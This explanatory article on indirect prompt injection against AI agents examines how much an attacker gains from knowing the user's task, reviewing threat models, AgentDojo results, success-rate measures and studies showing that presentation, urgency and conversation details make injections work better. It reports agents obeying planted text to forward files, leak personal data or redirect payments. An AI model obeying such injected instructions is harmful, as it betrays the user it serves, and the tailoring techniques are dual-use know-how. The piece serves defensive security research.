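# Attacker knowledge in prompt injection: how much success depends on knowing the user's task

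## What is indirect prompt injection, and what can an attacker know?

Indirect prompt injection attacks an AI agent through the material it reads. An agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by calling tools such as an email account, a web browser or a file system. The attacker cannot type into the agent directly, so they plant instructions, or just misleading content, in a web page, document or email that the agent reads as it works. If the attack succeeds, the agent does something its user never asked for, such as forwarding private files or paying the wrong account. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect version in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems.

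The attacker normally has to write the planted text, called the injection or payload, before the user has asked for anything. An attacker who knew the request in advance could write an injection to match it, but otherwise the injection has to work whatever the user asks. It isn't obvious how much knowing the request helps. The answer matters to people who build defences because the request is one of the few things about the system that an outsider usually can't look up.

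### One email among twelve

When a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email, that request is the user task. The agent already has a system message from its developer, which sets out its role and lists the tools it may call. The model reasons that the task requires the inbox and calls the email tool, which returns the messages as text. The model reads that text, then either calls another tool or writes the summary. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing as the typical design of an agent.

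Suppose an attacker sent one of the twelve unread messages in the inbox. Part of it asks whatever software may be processing the inbox to forward a certain document to an outside address. Getting the agent to forward the document is the attacker goal. The attacker needs no special access, since anyone can send an email. A well-behaved agent reports the odd request to the user, while a hijacked agent sends the document. The hijacked agent may also summarize the other eleven messages well, which leaves the user little reason to suspect anything.

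Untrusted text enters the model's input when the email tool returns its result. Until then, everything in the input came from the developer, the user or the model itself. Software joins the system message, the user's request and the tool results into one long sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model works on), with special markers showing where each part begins. As Hofer and colleagues point out, only those markers separate the parts. The model processes the attacker's sentence in the same way as the user's.

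*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with databases. Attackers have long used the entry fields of web pages to send commands to databases, and programmers learned to stop them by passing those entries in a form that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, so David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. Some researchers want to build in a separation between data and instructions. *ASIDE* (2025), for instance, changes the architecture so that data tokens enter the model in a different numerical form from instruction tokens.

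Developers also train models to respect the markers, with mixed results. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models to detect which speaker a model associates with a passage. That activity depended more on how the passage sounded than on which marker it carried. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate correlated with the measured confusion about the speaker, rising from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

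Perfect labels would still leave some cases open, because some of the text in an inbox should influence what the agent does. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document with a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat that sentence as content if the user wants a summary of the document, but as a legitimate command if the user has told it to carry out the document's instructions. Whether a piece of text is an injection therefore depends on the user's task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) frames this as a question of authority, since the author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains but not what a visitor's agent does.

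### Direct injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might type a message that makes a shop's support bot ignore the developer's instructions and recommend a competitor, which harms the developer. In an indirect injection, a third party supplies the hostile text, and it usually harms the user.

People often group both kinds of prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which work against the model designer's intentions, from prompt injections, which work against the user's. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, adds that the categories overlap but neither contains the other. Extracting a support bot's confidential instructions,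 for example, is only an injection, while coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model is only a jailbreak, because there are no developer's instructions to override.

A jailbreaker always knows the user task because they wrote it, and so does a direct attacker. Only an indirect attacker might not know it.

### What the attacker may know

Researchers have to decide how much their imagined attacker knows before they can measure anything. They call these assumptions a threat model, and threat models for prompt injection vary a good deal. Hofer and colleagues distinguish access to the model from knowledge of the particular case, which is probably the most useful distinction.

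Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how each change to the injection would alter the probability of a given output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities for each possible token or only the finished text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the model.

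An attacker's access to the model doesn't determine what they know about the case. A stranger can download an open model and study its weights without knowing who will open the poisoned email or why, while a colleague of the user may know exactly what the user is about to ask, even if they have never queried the model.

The system's design sits between the model and the user's request. It consists of the tools the agent can call, the format of those calls, and the developer's instructions. Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows all of this. Damianakis and Psounis assume the attacker knows whether the target is a chatbot, an assistant or an agent, but has not seen the exact wording of its system message. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the attacker can inspect the public tool interface and any exposed part of the workspace, but not the private instructions or safety logic.

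An attacker can often easily find a user's name or employer, and one who emails the user already has their address. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a small test of how much knowing the names of the user and the model helps an attacker. Earlier conversation between the user and the agent is much harder for an outsider to learn, although someone already on an email thread with the user will have seen some of what the agent sees.

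An attacker may know what kind of task a user will give without knowing the exact task. For example, they may know that the target is an email assistant, and that people ask email assistants for summaries, but not that this user will ask for a summary of unread mail. Hofer and colleagues study both levels of knowledge. Their "task-universal" attacker prepares an injection on a set of representative tasks and hopes it will work on unseen ones. Their "single-task" attacker knows the exact user task and also the state of the environment, including file names and recipients' addresses. Any advantage for the single-task attacker could therefore come from knowing these details rather than the task. An injection written for one known task is task-specific, and one written to work for any task is task-agnostic. The task-knowledge gap is the difference between their success rates, other things equal.

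Many real attackers probably know something about the user's task, but not everything. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the attacker is a vendor, buyer, seller or contributor to a software project, and controls only the content that such a person would normally control. This attacker knows which decisions people are likely to consult that content for, but not the exact task. For example, a seller needs no inside information to be fairly sure that an agent reading a product listing is helping somebody decide what to buy.

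The last kind of knowledge is how the agent or its defence responds to an injection. An adaptive attacker uses these responses to revise the injection. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, the attacker does this freely while searching for an attack. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows the user's instruction and may study the results of earlier attacks, but gets only one try at each test case and learns nothing from how the test cases turn out. Both attackers know the user's task, so that knowledge could not explain a difference in their success rates. In the inbox example, an attacker who subscribes to the same email assistant can test injections on a private account for weeks, but may still get only one attempt at the real user.

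### Why researchers grant the attacker so much

The habit of assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the system falls into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to testing machine learning. Their subject was inputs designed to make a model err, such as subtly altered images. They advised anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works, and argued that it is unreasonable to expect a defence algorithm to stay secret. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, but the reverse does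 not follow. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has ample computing power, because they want to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, and they treat how much computation that takes as a separate question.

The principle still allows for a key. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The user's task seems a poor candidate for such a secret. A user whose request leaks cannot replace it, because the user still wants the email summarised. Requests are also not drawn at random from a huge set, as cryptographic keys are, and "summarise my unread email" would probably be among an attacker's first guesses.

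Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require researchers to assume the attacker knows the user's task, because the task isn't part of the system's design. Hofer and colleagues apply the principle to tools and prompt templates but vary the attacker's knowledge of the task, which seems right. Assuming the attacker knows the task gives the worst case, which is appropriate for judging a defence, but estimating everyday risk requires an attacker who knows about as much as real attackers do.

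### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024. It simulates four workplaces and fills them with invented data such as emails, calendar entries and bank transactions. Each workplace has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal from the same workplace.

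| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, car rental) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo is useful for studying attacker knowledge because it pairs the same attacker goal with many different user tasks. A researcher can therefore hold the goal fixed and vary how much the injection reflects the user's task.

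AgentDojo inserts the injection where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and lets the agent work on the user task. A short program then checks the state of the simulated workplace to determine whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether the agent sent a document to an outside address. Debenedetti and colleagues used a program instead of a second language model to judge the outcome because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

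The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker goal:

ASR = runs in which the agent achieves the attacker goal ÷ all attacked runs

An agent that carries out the attacker goal in 63 of the 629 cases has an ASR of about 10%. Averages like this can hide large differences between groups of cases. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, the ASR was 92% across the Slack cases, where attackers control a large part of what the tools return, but zero for one travel goal. That goal required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal details. The agent often did only one, which counts as a failure for the attacker.

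A low ASR can also mean that the agent isn't very capable. The more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also report how many user tasks an agent completes, with and without an attack.

AgentDojo also places injections where the agent will look, which a real attacker has to leave to chance. It does this using a list of the tool calls needed to complete each user task. The ASR therefore measures how often the agent obeys an injection it has come across. In the inbox example, it leaves out the possibility that the user never asks about email that day. *Beyond Instruction Override* likewise pairs each attack with a user task that leads the agent to the decision the attacker wants to influence. If knowing the task mainly helps an attacker choose where to plant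 the text, neither test will show that benefit.

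## How can the value of knowing the user's task be measured?

To find out what knowing the user's task is worth, a researcher has to compare two attackers who are alike except that only one of them knows the task. Let s(x,u) be the chance that injection x succeeds when the user task is u. The informed attacker can pick the best injection for each task. The uninformed attacker has to choose one injection in advance and accept how it does across all the tasks the user might set. Their best possible success rates are:

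Informed attacker = average over u of [ max over x of s(x,u) ]

Uninformed attacker = max over x of [ average over u of s(x,u) ]

The task-knowledge gap is the informed attacker's average success rate minus the uninformed attacker's. Both averages weight each task by how likely the user is to ask for it.

In theory this gap can't be negative. The informed attacker can use the same injection as the uninformed attacker, and would switch only to one that works better on the user's task. The informed attacker therefore does at least as well on every task, and so on average. The gap is zero if one injection is the best choice for every task the user might set. Decision theorists call this gap the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing.

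### An example with two tasks

Suppose the user might set task A or task B, and the attacker has three injections to choose from.

| Injection | Success on A | Success on B | Average if A and B are equally likely | Average if A occurs 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Suited to A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Suited to B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Best for each task (needs task knowledge) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

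If the tasks are equally likely, the uninformed attacker should use the general injection, which succeeds 40% of the time. The informed attacker succeeds 60% of the time, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If A occurs 80% of the time, the uninformed attacker does better with the injection tailored to A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

Betting on A beats using the general injection once A makes up more than 60% of requests. Above that share, an uninformed attacker does worse than an informed one only when the user asks for B, so the gap between them keeps shrinking as B gets rarer. The gap is 5 points when A makes up 90% of requests and zero when A is certain, so an attacker who can predict the task gains little from being told it.

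Two simple comparisons can overstate the value of knowing the task. Comparing tailored injections with the general one gives a 20-point difference even when A occurs 80% of the time. Knowing the task then adds only 10 points, because an uninformed attacker would do better to use the A injection than the general one. Comparing the A injection's success on the two tasks gives a 50-point difference, but this measures the loss from guessing wrong, and an attacker who is unsure of the task can avoid most of that loss by using the general injection.

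### The threat model in Google DeepMind's Gemini report

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, define their attacker's aim in almost the same way as the uninformed attacker's rate above. Their report describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models against attackers who want to steal private data, such as a passport number that came up earlier in the user's conversation. The attacker knows neither the private data, d, nor the user's request, so the best injection is the one with the highest success averaged over both:

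max over x of [ average over u and d of s(x,u,d) ]

An attack succeeds if it makes the model call a tool that sends out the private data in the right format. An outsider can't calculate an attack's average success rate over real conversations, because they don't know what users ask for or what their private data looks like. Shi and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker makes up a set of conversations, tunes the injection on those, and hopes that real conversations are similar enough for it to work.

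They worry most about universal attacks, which work in many contexts, because an attacker can build one with little effort and use it against many users at once. The two-task example shows why this is reasonable. If an attacker emails 10,000 people whose agents all read the message, the general injection hijacks about 4,000 of them. Knowing everyone's task would add 2,000 more, but the attacker would have to find out what 10,000 people were about to ask. An attacker targeting one person might well decide that a 20-point higher chance of success justifies an afternoon's research.

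The report isn't entirely consistent about what the attacker knows. The formula treats the request as unknown, but the list of the attacker's capabilities includes knowing it, and in the report's example the attacker knows that the user regularly asks for a summary of unread email. In the experiments, each scenario has 2,000 prompts with different conversations and private data but the same user request, such as summarising the latest email. A high success rate in these tests means that an injection works across many conversations, but it might not work across many tasks, so the results can't be used to estimate the task-knowledge gap.

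### Why a measured gap can be zero or negative

The formulas assume that both attackers find the best injection available to them. In practice, attackers and researchers search for a limited time and use the best injection they find. If the informed attacker finds an injection that works 30% of the time on each task, while the uninformed attacker finds the general one that works 40% of the time, the measured gap is minus 10 percentage points. The gap is negative because the informed attacker failed to exploit their knowledge of the task, not because that knowledge hurt them.

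When Hofer and colleagues used a strong model to write the injections, their universal attacks did about as well as attacks tailored to a single task. With a weaker model, the tailored attacks did much better. The researchers suggest that testing each candidate on many tasks helps the search escape local optima, which are injections that no small change improves but that are still far from the best.

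Scoring errors may also have affected the comparison between single-task and universal searches. Hofer and colleagues used a language model to score candidate attacks during the search. When the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only about half of the attacks scored as successful actually succeeded. One such error can end a single-task search early. The universal search stopped only when 80% of its 18 training cases scored well, so one error would rarely end it.

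Researchers could guard against this by letting the informed attacker also try the best general injection and keep whichever works better on each task. Debenedetti and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o and four general-purpose wordings. The best single wording succeeded in about 48% of cases, and at least one of the four succeeded in about 58%.

Those 10 points include more than the value of fitting the wording to the user's task. Part of the gain may come from fitting the wording to the attacker's goal, which the attacker already knows, and part is luck. Suppose four wordings each have an independent 30% chance of working on any task. Knowing the task wouldn't help the attacker choose among them, yet at least one of the four would succeed in 76% of cases. To correct for this luck, researchers can choose the injection for each task using one set of runs and then measure its success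 on fresh ones.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. One of their examples is a jailbreaking study that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each prompt, while the older method had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

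To measure fairly how much an attacker gains from knowing the user's task, a researcher has to hold at least five things fixed: the attacker's goal, the placement of the injection, the search budget, the feedback that guides the search, and the model under attack. If another model writes the injections, that model has to stay the same too.

Hofer and colleagues used the same target models, test cases and injection-writing model for both attackers, but other conditions differed. Their universal injections had to work for any attacker goal, while each tailored injection had to work for only one. Real attackers know their own goal even if they know nothing about the user, so this requirement handicaps the universal attack for a reason unrelated to the user's task. The search for tailored injections also received the agent's full reply and tool calls after each attempt, while the universal search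 received scores averaged over its training tasks.

An equal search budget is harder to define. A universal search took Hofer and colleagues about 2.4 hours and a single-task search about 0.6 hours, so each universal injection got four times as much search time. But tailoring an injection to each of their 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal takes about 48 hours, twenty times as long as one universal search. Equal time per injection is probably the right standard for an attacker targeting one victim, and equal total time for an attacker targeting thousands.

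An injection's success depends partly on where it appears in a tool's output. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of the output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o. If tailored injections tended to appear in better positions than general ones, a researcher could mistake the effect of position for the effect of knowing the user's task.

*Beyond Instruction Override* compares different kinds of false claim, but its design would also suit a comparison of texts written with and without knowledge of the user's task. Within each of its 90 cases, only the planted text changes, while the user task, the attacker's role, the location of the text and the harmful outcome stay the same. Each kind of claim has up to three independently written versions, so one lucky phrasing is less likely to decide the result.

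The scoring method also has to make each type of error at the same rate for both kinds of injection. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, where attacks actually succeed half the time on both. If the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it can report a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Tailored injections might be harder to score, since the action the attacker wants may closely resemble what the user asked for.

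The risk seems greatest when researchers count partial successes. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports results from two ways of scoring the same 14,560 runs of an agent system. The full success rates were similar, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one method found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%.

### Reading the injection and obeying it

An injection has to reach the agent before it can do anything. The chance of success is therefore a product:

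chance of success = chance that the agent reads the injection × chance that it obeys after reading it

Exposure is the chance that the agent reads the injection, and compliance is the chance that it then obeys. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measured them separately for systems that search the web and write a report. The attacker's aim was to get a made-up product or service into the report by adding text to a page that ordinary users can edit, such as a Reddit thread. The experimenters simulated this by altering search results on their way to the system, without editing live pages. With one page poisoned per topic, a system named Co-STORM retrieved the text in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the fake entity in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Poisoning three pages raised exposure to 66.1% for Co-STORM, and from 76.2% to at least 87.5% for STORM,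 a similar system.

Knowing the task could help an attacker with either factor. In those experiments, the attacker used the topic to decide which pages to poison. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) includes a comparison attack that uses the user's query only to make retrieval more likely and leaves the malicious instruction unchanged.

Suppose that in the two-task example, A and B are equally likely, the agent reads an email only under task A and a shared document only under task B, and the attacker can plant text in just one of them. The informed attacker picks the right place and the right injection, and succeeds 60% of the time. The uninformed attacker does best to put the A injection in the email. That injection works 60% of the time under task A, but the agent never reads it under task B, so the attacker succeeds 30% of the time overall. The gap is now 30 points instead of 20,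 and all of it comes from exposure, because both attackers' injections work equally well once the agent reads them.

If the attacker can plant text in both the email and the document, knowing the task no longer raises the success rate. An agent that opens the email must be doing task A, so the attacker can put the A injection there and the B injection in the document, and succeed 60% of the time without knowing the task.

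AgentDojo would not capture these effects, because it places every injection where the agent will look, which gives every simulated attacker some knowledge of the task. In this example, such a test would find a gap of 20 points between the tailored injections and the general one, but the true gap is 30 points if the attacker can reach only one place and zero if they can reach both. The Gemini tests also assume that the model always retrieves the injection, so they too measure only differences in compliance.

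Some exposure failures have nothing to do with the attacker's knowledge. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They ran 50 test cases in two ways, starting the agent on the page with the injection or making it find the page itself. When the agent had to find the page, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 50% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 46% to 10% for OpenAI's Operator. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the researchers had picked the 50 cases for their high success rates in earlier tests.

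Liao and colleagues also checked by hand why attacks failed when the agents had to find the page. Claude never reached it in 15 of its 25 failures. Operator got lost in only 4 of its 45 failures, and its safety checks stopped 30. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 always found the page. Agents getting lost is therefore a temporary obstacle for attackers, but even a very capable agent has no reason to visit a page that the user's task doesn't involve.

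An agent can comply with an injected instruction without fully achieving the attacker's goal. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses AgentDojo but scores the two separately. For example, an agent that sends money to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line has complied, but it fails AgentDojo's official check. An attacker who knows exact file names or addresses might do better on the official check without being any better at persuading the agent, and comparing the two scores would show this.

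### One attempt or several

Besides ASR, Hofer and colleagues report Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. If p is the chance that one attempt works on a given case, and the attempts are independent, then:

ASR = average over cases of p

Success@N = average over cases of [ 1 − (1 − p)^N ]

These measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders, because repeated attempts help most when an attack has a small chance of success on many cases. Suppose one attack always works on two of ten test cases and never on the other eight. Its ASR and Success@4 are both 20%, because extra attempts gain nothing. Another attack that works 10% of the time on all ten cases has an ASR of only 10% but a Success@4 of 34%.

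Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in their jailbreaking experiments. As they made the model's output more random, the single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the most extreme settings. But the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more prompts now had a small chance of working instead of none.

The choice of measure changes the task-knowledge gap that Hofer and colleagues found on GPT-5. The tailored attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.5% and the universal ones 4.7%, so there was almost no gap. With four attempts, the tailored attacks succeeded on about 14% of the test cases and the universal ones on 30%, a gap of about 16 points in favor of the universal attacks. Hofer and colleagues conclude that tailoring produced reliable success on a few cases, while the universal attacks had a smaller chance on many more.

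The universal figures are probably less certain than they look, because they come from only four searches, which produced four injections used on all 80 pairs. The tailored attacks came from 320 separate searches. One unusually good universal injection could therefore account for much of the difference.

ASR is the better measure when the attacker can get only one message to the agent, and Success@N is better when the attacker can send several to the same user. But Success@N may overstate the attacker's chances, because a user who notices the first attempt can block the sender.

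## Do names, past conversations and other context help an attacker?

An attacker who doesn't know the user's task may still know the user's name, the model behind the agent, or what the user and the agent discussed in past conversations. Researchers have tested a few such facts, and most help the attacker little.

### Naming the user and the model

Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 whether knowing the user's and model's names helps an attacker against GPT-4o. The standard AgentDojo injection is written as a message from the user to the model, and the attacker can either fill in both names or use generic wording. The ASR was 45.8% with generic wording and 47.7% with both names correct. Getting either name wrong cut the ASR roughly in half.

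A year later, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) repeated the test, also with GPT-4o, but with a different attacker goal in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. Their attacker wants a banking agent to email out personal data it has seen while working for the user, such as an account balance or a home address.

| Names in the injection | ASR in the 2024 test | ASR in the 2025 test |
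|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

The 2024 percentages match whole numbers of successes out of AgentDojo's 629 test cases. By that count, the attack succeeded 288 times without names and 12 more times with both correct names, but six fewer times with only the correct model name. There is no obvious reason why a correct model name would make the attack less successful, so a difference of a dozen cases may well be chance. A wrong name reduced successes by about 140, which is far too many to be chance, probably because it gives the agent evidence that the message isn't genuine.

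An attacker who doesn't know the names can leave them out to avoid the penalty for a wrong one, so knowing them adds only 1.9 points. A right guess gains 1.9 points and a wrong one loses about 22, so guessing helps on average only if the attacker is more than 92% sure. Someone who emails a particular person can be that sure of the user's name, but is less likely to be that sure of the model, since the company behind an email assistant can switch models without telling anyone.

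In the 2025 test the gain from both names was larger, at 4.1 points, and the loss from a wrong name was much smaller, at 1.59 points. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the test was small. Alizadeh and colleagues had 16 user tasks and four versions of the attacker's request, which makes 64 test cases if the name test used them all. A loss of 1.59 points is then a single case, and a gain of 4.1 points is two or three. In one of the four versions the attacker asked only for the user's password, which GPT-4o never revealed, so a quarter of the cases would probably have failed whatever names the attacker used. The success rate also started at 12.69%, so it couldn't fall by 22 points as it did in 2024. But a wrong name also removed a smaller share of the successes, an eighth compared with half in 2024, so the large penalty may be specific to the first test.

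A wrong name doesn't always stop an agent from following an injection, either. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a trap for AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, in which the defender plants an injection to try to make the attacking agent report which model it is. One version addressed every agent as Mixtral, an open model, whatever the agent really was. Across that version and one without the false name, agents answered 27 times and never gave their true name. Some of those addressed as Mixtral said they were Mixtral.

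### Wording matters more than names

Changing an injection's wording or presentation helps an attacker far more than adding names. The four general-purpose wordings that Debenedetti and colleagues compared differed widely in success. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) found an even larger effect from presentation. Their attacker sees neither the user's request nor the agent's internal prompts. Changing how the injection was presented raised the average ASR on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05% across six open models. On GPT-4o, the plain version succeeded 6.4% of the time and the best of seven alternatives 40.1%. Picking the best of seven afterwards inflates that figure, but the gain of about 34 points is still far larger than the 1.9 points that names added on the same model.

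Knowing which model runs the agent helps an attacker tailor the injection's presentation to that model, rather than address it by name. Versions made for the target model succeeded about 32% of the time on the six open models, while versions made for some other model averaged about 9%. An attacker who doesn't know the model can use a version designed for several models at once, which beat the plain injection on all three models Chang and colleagues tested.

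GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and results on it are now out of date. Developers have since trained models to resist injections, and AgentDojo's standard wording has been public throughout. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tried that wording, with both names correct, on three much newer models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 luna. They ran ten AgentDojo tasks four times each, and the attack failed in all 40 runs on every model. Correct names were not enough to make the attack work, but this isn't a repeat of the name test because they didn't try a version without names.

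In the same ten tasks, the models often obeyed a plain request from somebody the user knew. For example, a friend who is owed a refund asks for the money to go to a relative instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash carried out such requests in 34 of 40 runs, and the other two models did so in 24 each. The plain wording may not be the only reason, because these requests also changed the thing the user had asked for, while AgentDojo's attack demanded something unrelated. Lia and Dipta also tested a third text, which made an unrelated demand without using the names or posing as the user. It succeeded in 7 of 40 runs on GPT-5.6 luna and never on the other two. This suggests that these models resist such attacks largely because the demand is unrelated to the user's task. The study's system prompt may also have affected the results, since it told the agents never to ask for confirmation and to do only what the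 user explicitly asked.

There is only weak evidence that an attacker gains by learning who the user trusts and then posing as, say, a boss rather than a roommate. In the main experiment by Lia and Dipta, which covered 16 models and about 200 scenarios, agents acted on a third person's request at similar rates whoever the sender was: 40.3% for family or household members, 47.8% for friends, 43.5% for coworkers and managers, and 39.3% for roommates. The scenarios differed between these groups, so the small differences may have nothing to do with the sender. All of the senders were people in the user's life, and a stranger might do worse.

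### Reading an earlier conversation

A past conversation between a user and an agent contains much more than a name. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) simulates an attacker who has read such a conversation, perhaps through a malicious plugin, but cannot change it. The attacker picks a detail from the conversation, such as a failed payment, and cites it as a reason for the action they want. They can plant only one message and get no feedback in time to revise it.

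On Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the overall ASR on AgentDojo was 20.3% with the standard injection and 33.8% with the new one. It rose in all four workplaces, from 52.3% to 74.7% in Banking and from 12.1% to 21.1% in Workspace. It rose more on InjecAgent, from 40.8% to 87.3%. InjecAgent is a simpler benchmark that feeds a poisoned tool result straight to the model and doesn't test how the model plans its work. Han and colleagues conclude that observing harmless conversations strengthens an attack.

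Their abstract gives the ASR on AgentDojo as 67.4%, about twice the figure above. This looks like a mistake. In the main results table, 67.4% is the share of user tasks that the agent still completed while under attack, and the ASR is 33.8%.

The larger problem is that the new attack not only uses a detail from the conversation but also argues harder for the action than the standard injection does, for instance by making it sound urgent. The results for rival methods suggest that the stronger argument accounts for most of the gain. In the results Han and colleagues listed, the method of Chang and colleagues, whose attacker reads none of the user's conversation, reached 32.3% on AgentDojo and 85.8% on InjecAgent, 1.5 points below the new attack on each. An attacker could therefore have gained 12 of the new attack's 13.5 extra points over the standard injection on AgentDojo, and 45 of the 46.5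 on InjecAgent, without reading the conversation. On two other models, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Chang and colleagues' method trailed by 2.0 and 3.7 points.

This comparison can't settle the matter, because a different method might have different strengths. Perhaps the conversation is very helpful and the rival makes up for its absence in some other way. A second experiment gets closer to an answer by adding the two ingredients separately, on AgentDojo and with no defence in place:

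| | Original framing | Rewritten to argue for the action |
|---|---|---|
| No detail from the conversation | 24.6% | 38.0% |
| Detail from the conversation | 29.5% | 44.6% |

Adding the detail raised the ASR by 4.9 points with the original framing and by 6.6 points with the rewritten one. Rewriting raised it by 13.4 points without the detail and by 15.1 points with it. The detail from the conversation therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the 20-point gain, and rewriting accounts for the rest.

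Even that share is uncertain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have no case counts or confidence intervals for these figures. They also ran the same four attacks against five defences. Rewriting an attack that already used the conversation made it more successful against all five, while adding the conversation to an attack that was already rewritten helped against three and hurt against two. Because the benefit of reading the conversation was inconsistent, some of the 6.6 points may be noise.

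Another of their experiments, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, held the information fixed and varied only the framing. Every injection used a detail from the conversation. Across the 272 pooled cases, the ASR was about 19% when the injection mentioned the detail without any pressure, and between 43% and 48% with three more insistent framings. Success evidently depended on how the injection used the detail, not just on including it.

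In the same data, injections that cited the user's earlier goal succeeded about as often as those that cited an event or a deadline. Without pressure, the rates were 14.5% and 11.6%, and with pressure they reached at most 45.7% and 46.5%. Injections that cited people and their roles succeeded most often, at 40.0% without pressure and up to 73.3% with it, but there were only 15 such cases. The groups also contained different cases, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

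None of these results measures how much knowing the current task helps an attacker. Han and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write the conversations as short exchanges based on existing customer-service and task-oriented dialogues. The model didn't see the AgentDojo or InjecAgent tasks, so in effect the attacker read about a different task from the one under way during the attack.

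Real conversations would probably help an attacker more, because one person's requests tend to be related. A user who asked last week about a disputed bill may well ask the agent to pay it today, and an attacker who had read the first conversation could guess the second. A realistic test would use a single user's history over several weeks. However, an attacker with a malicious plugin inside the system could perhaps read today's request too, and would not need to guess it. The simulated attacker, who can see past conversations but not the current one, is more like somebody who obtained an old transcript than somebody who still has access.

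### Not knowing where the text will land

Attackers may also not know what else the agent will read, or in what order. A system that summarises product reviews might read a hundred of them, only one of which is hostile, and the attacker can't tell where in the sequence it will appear.

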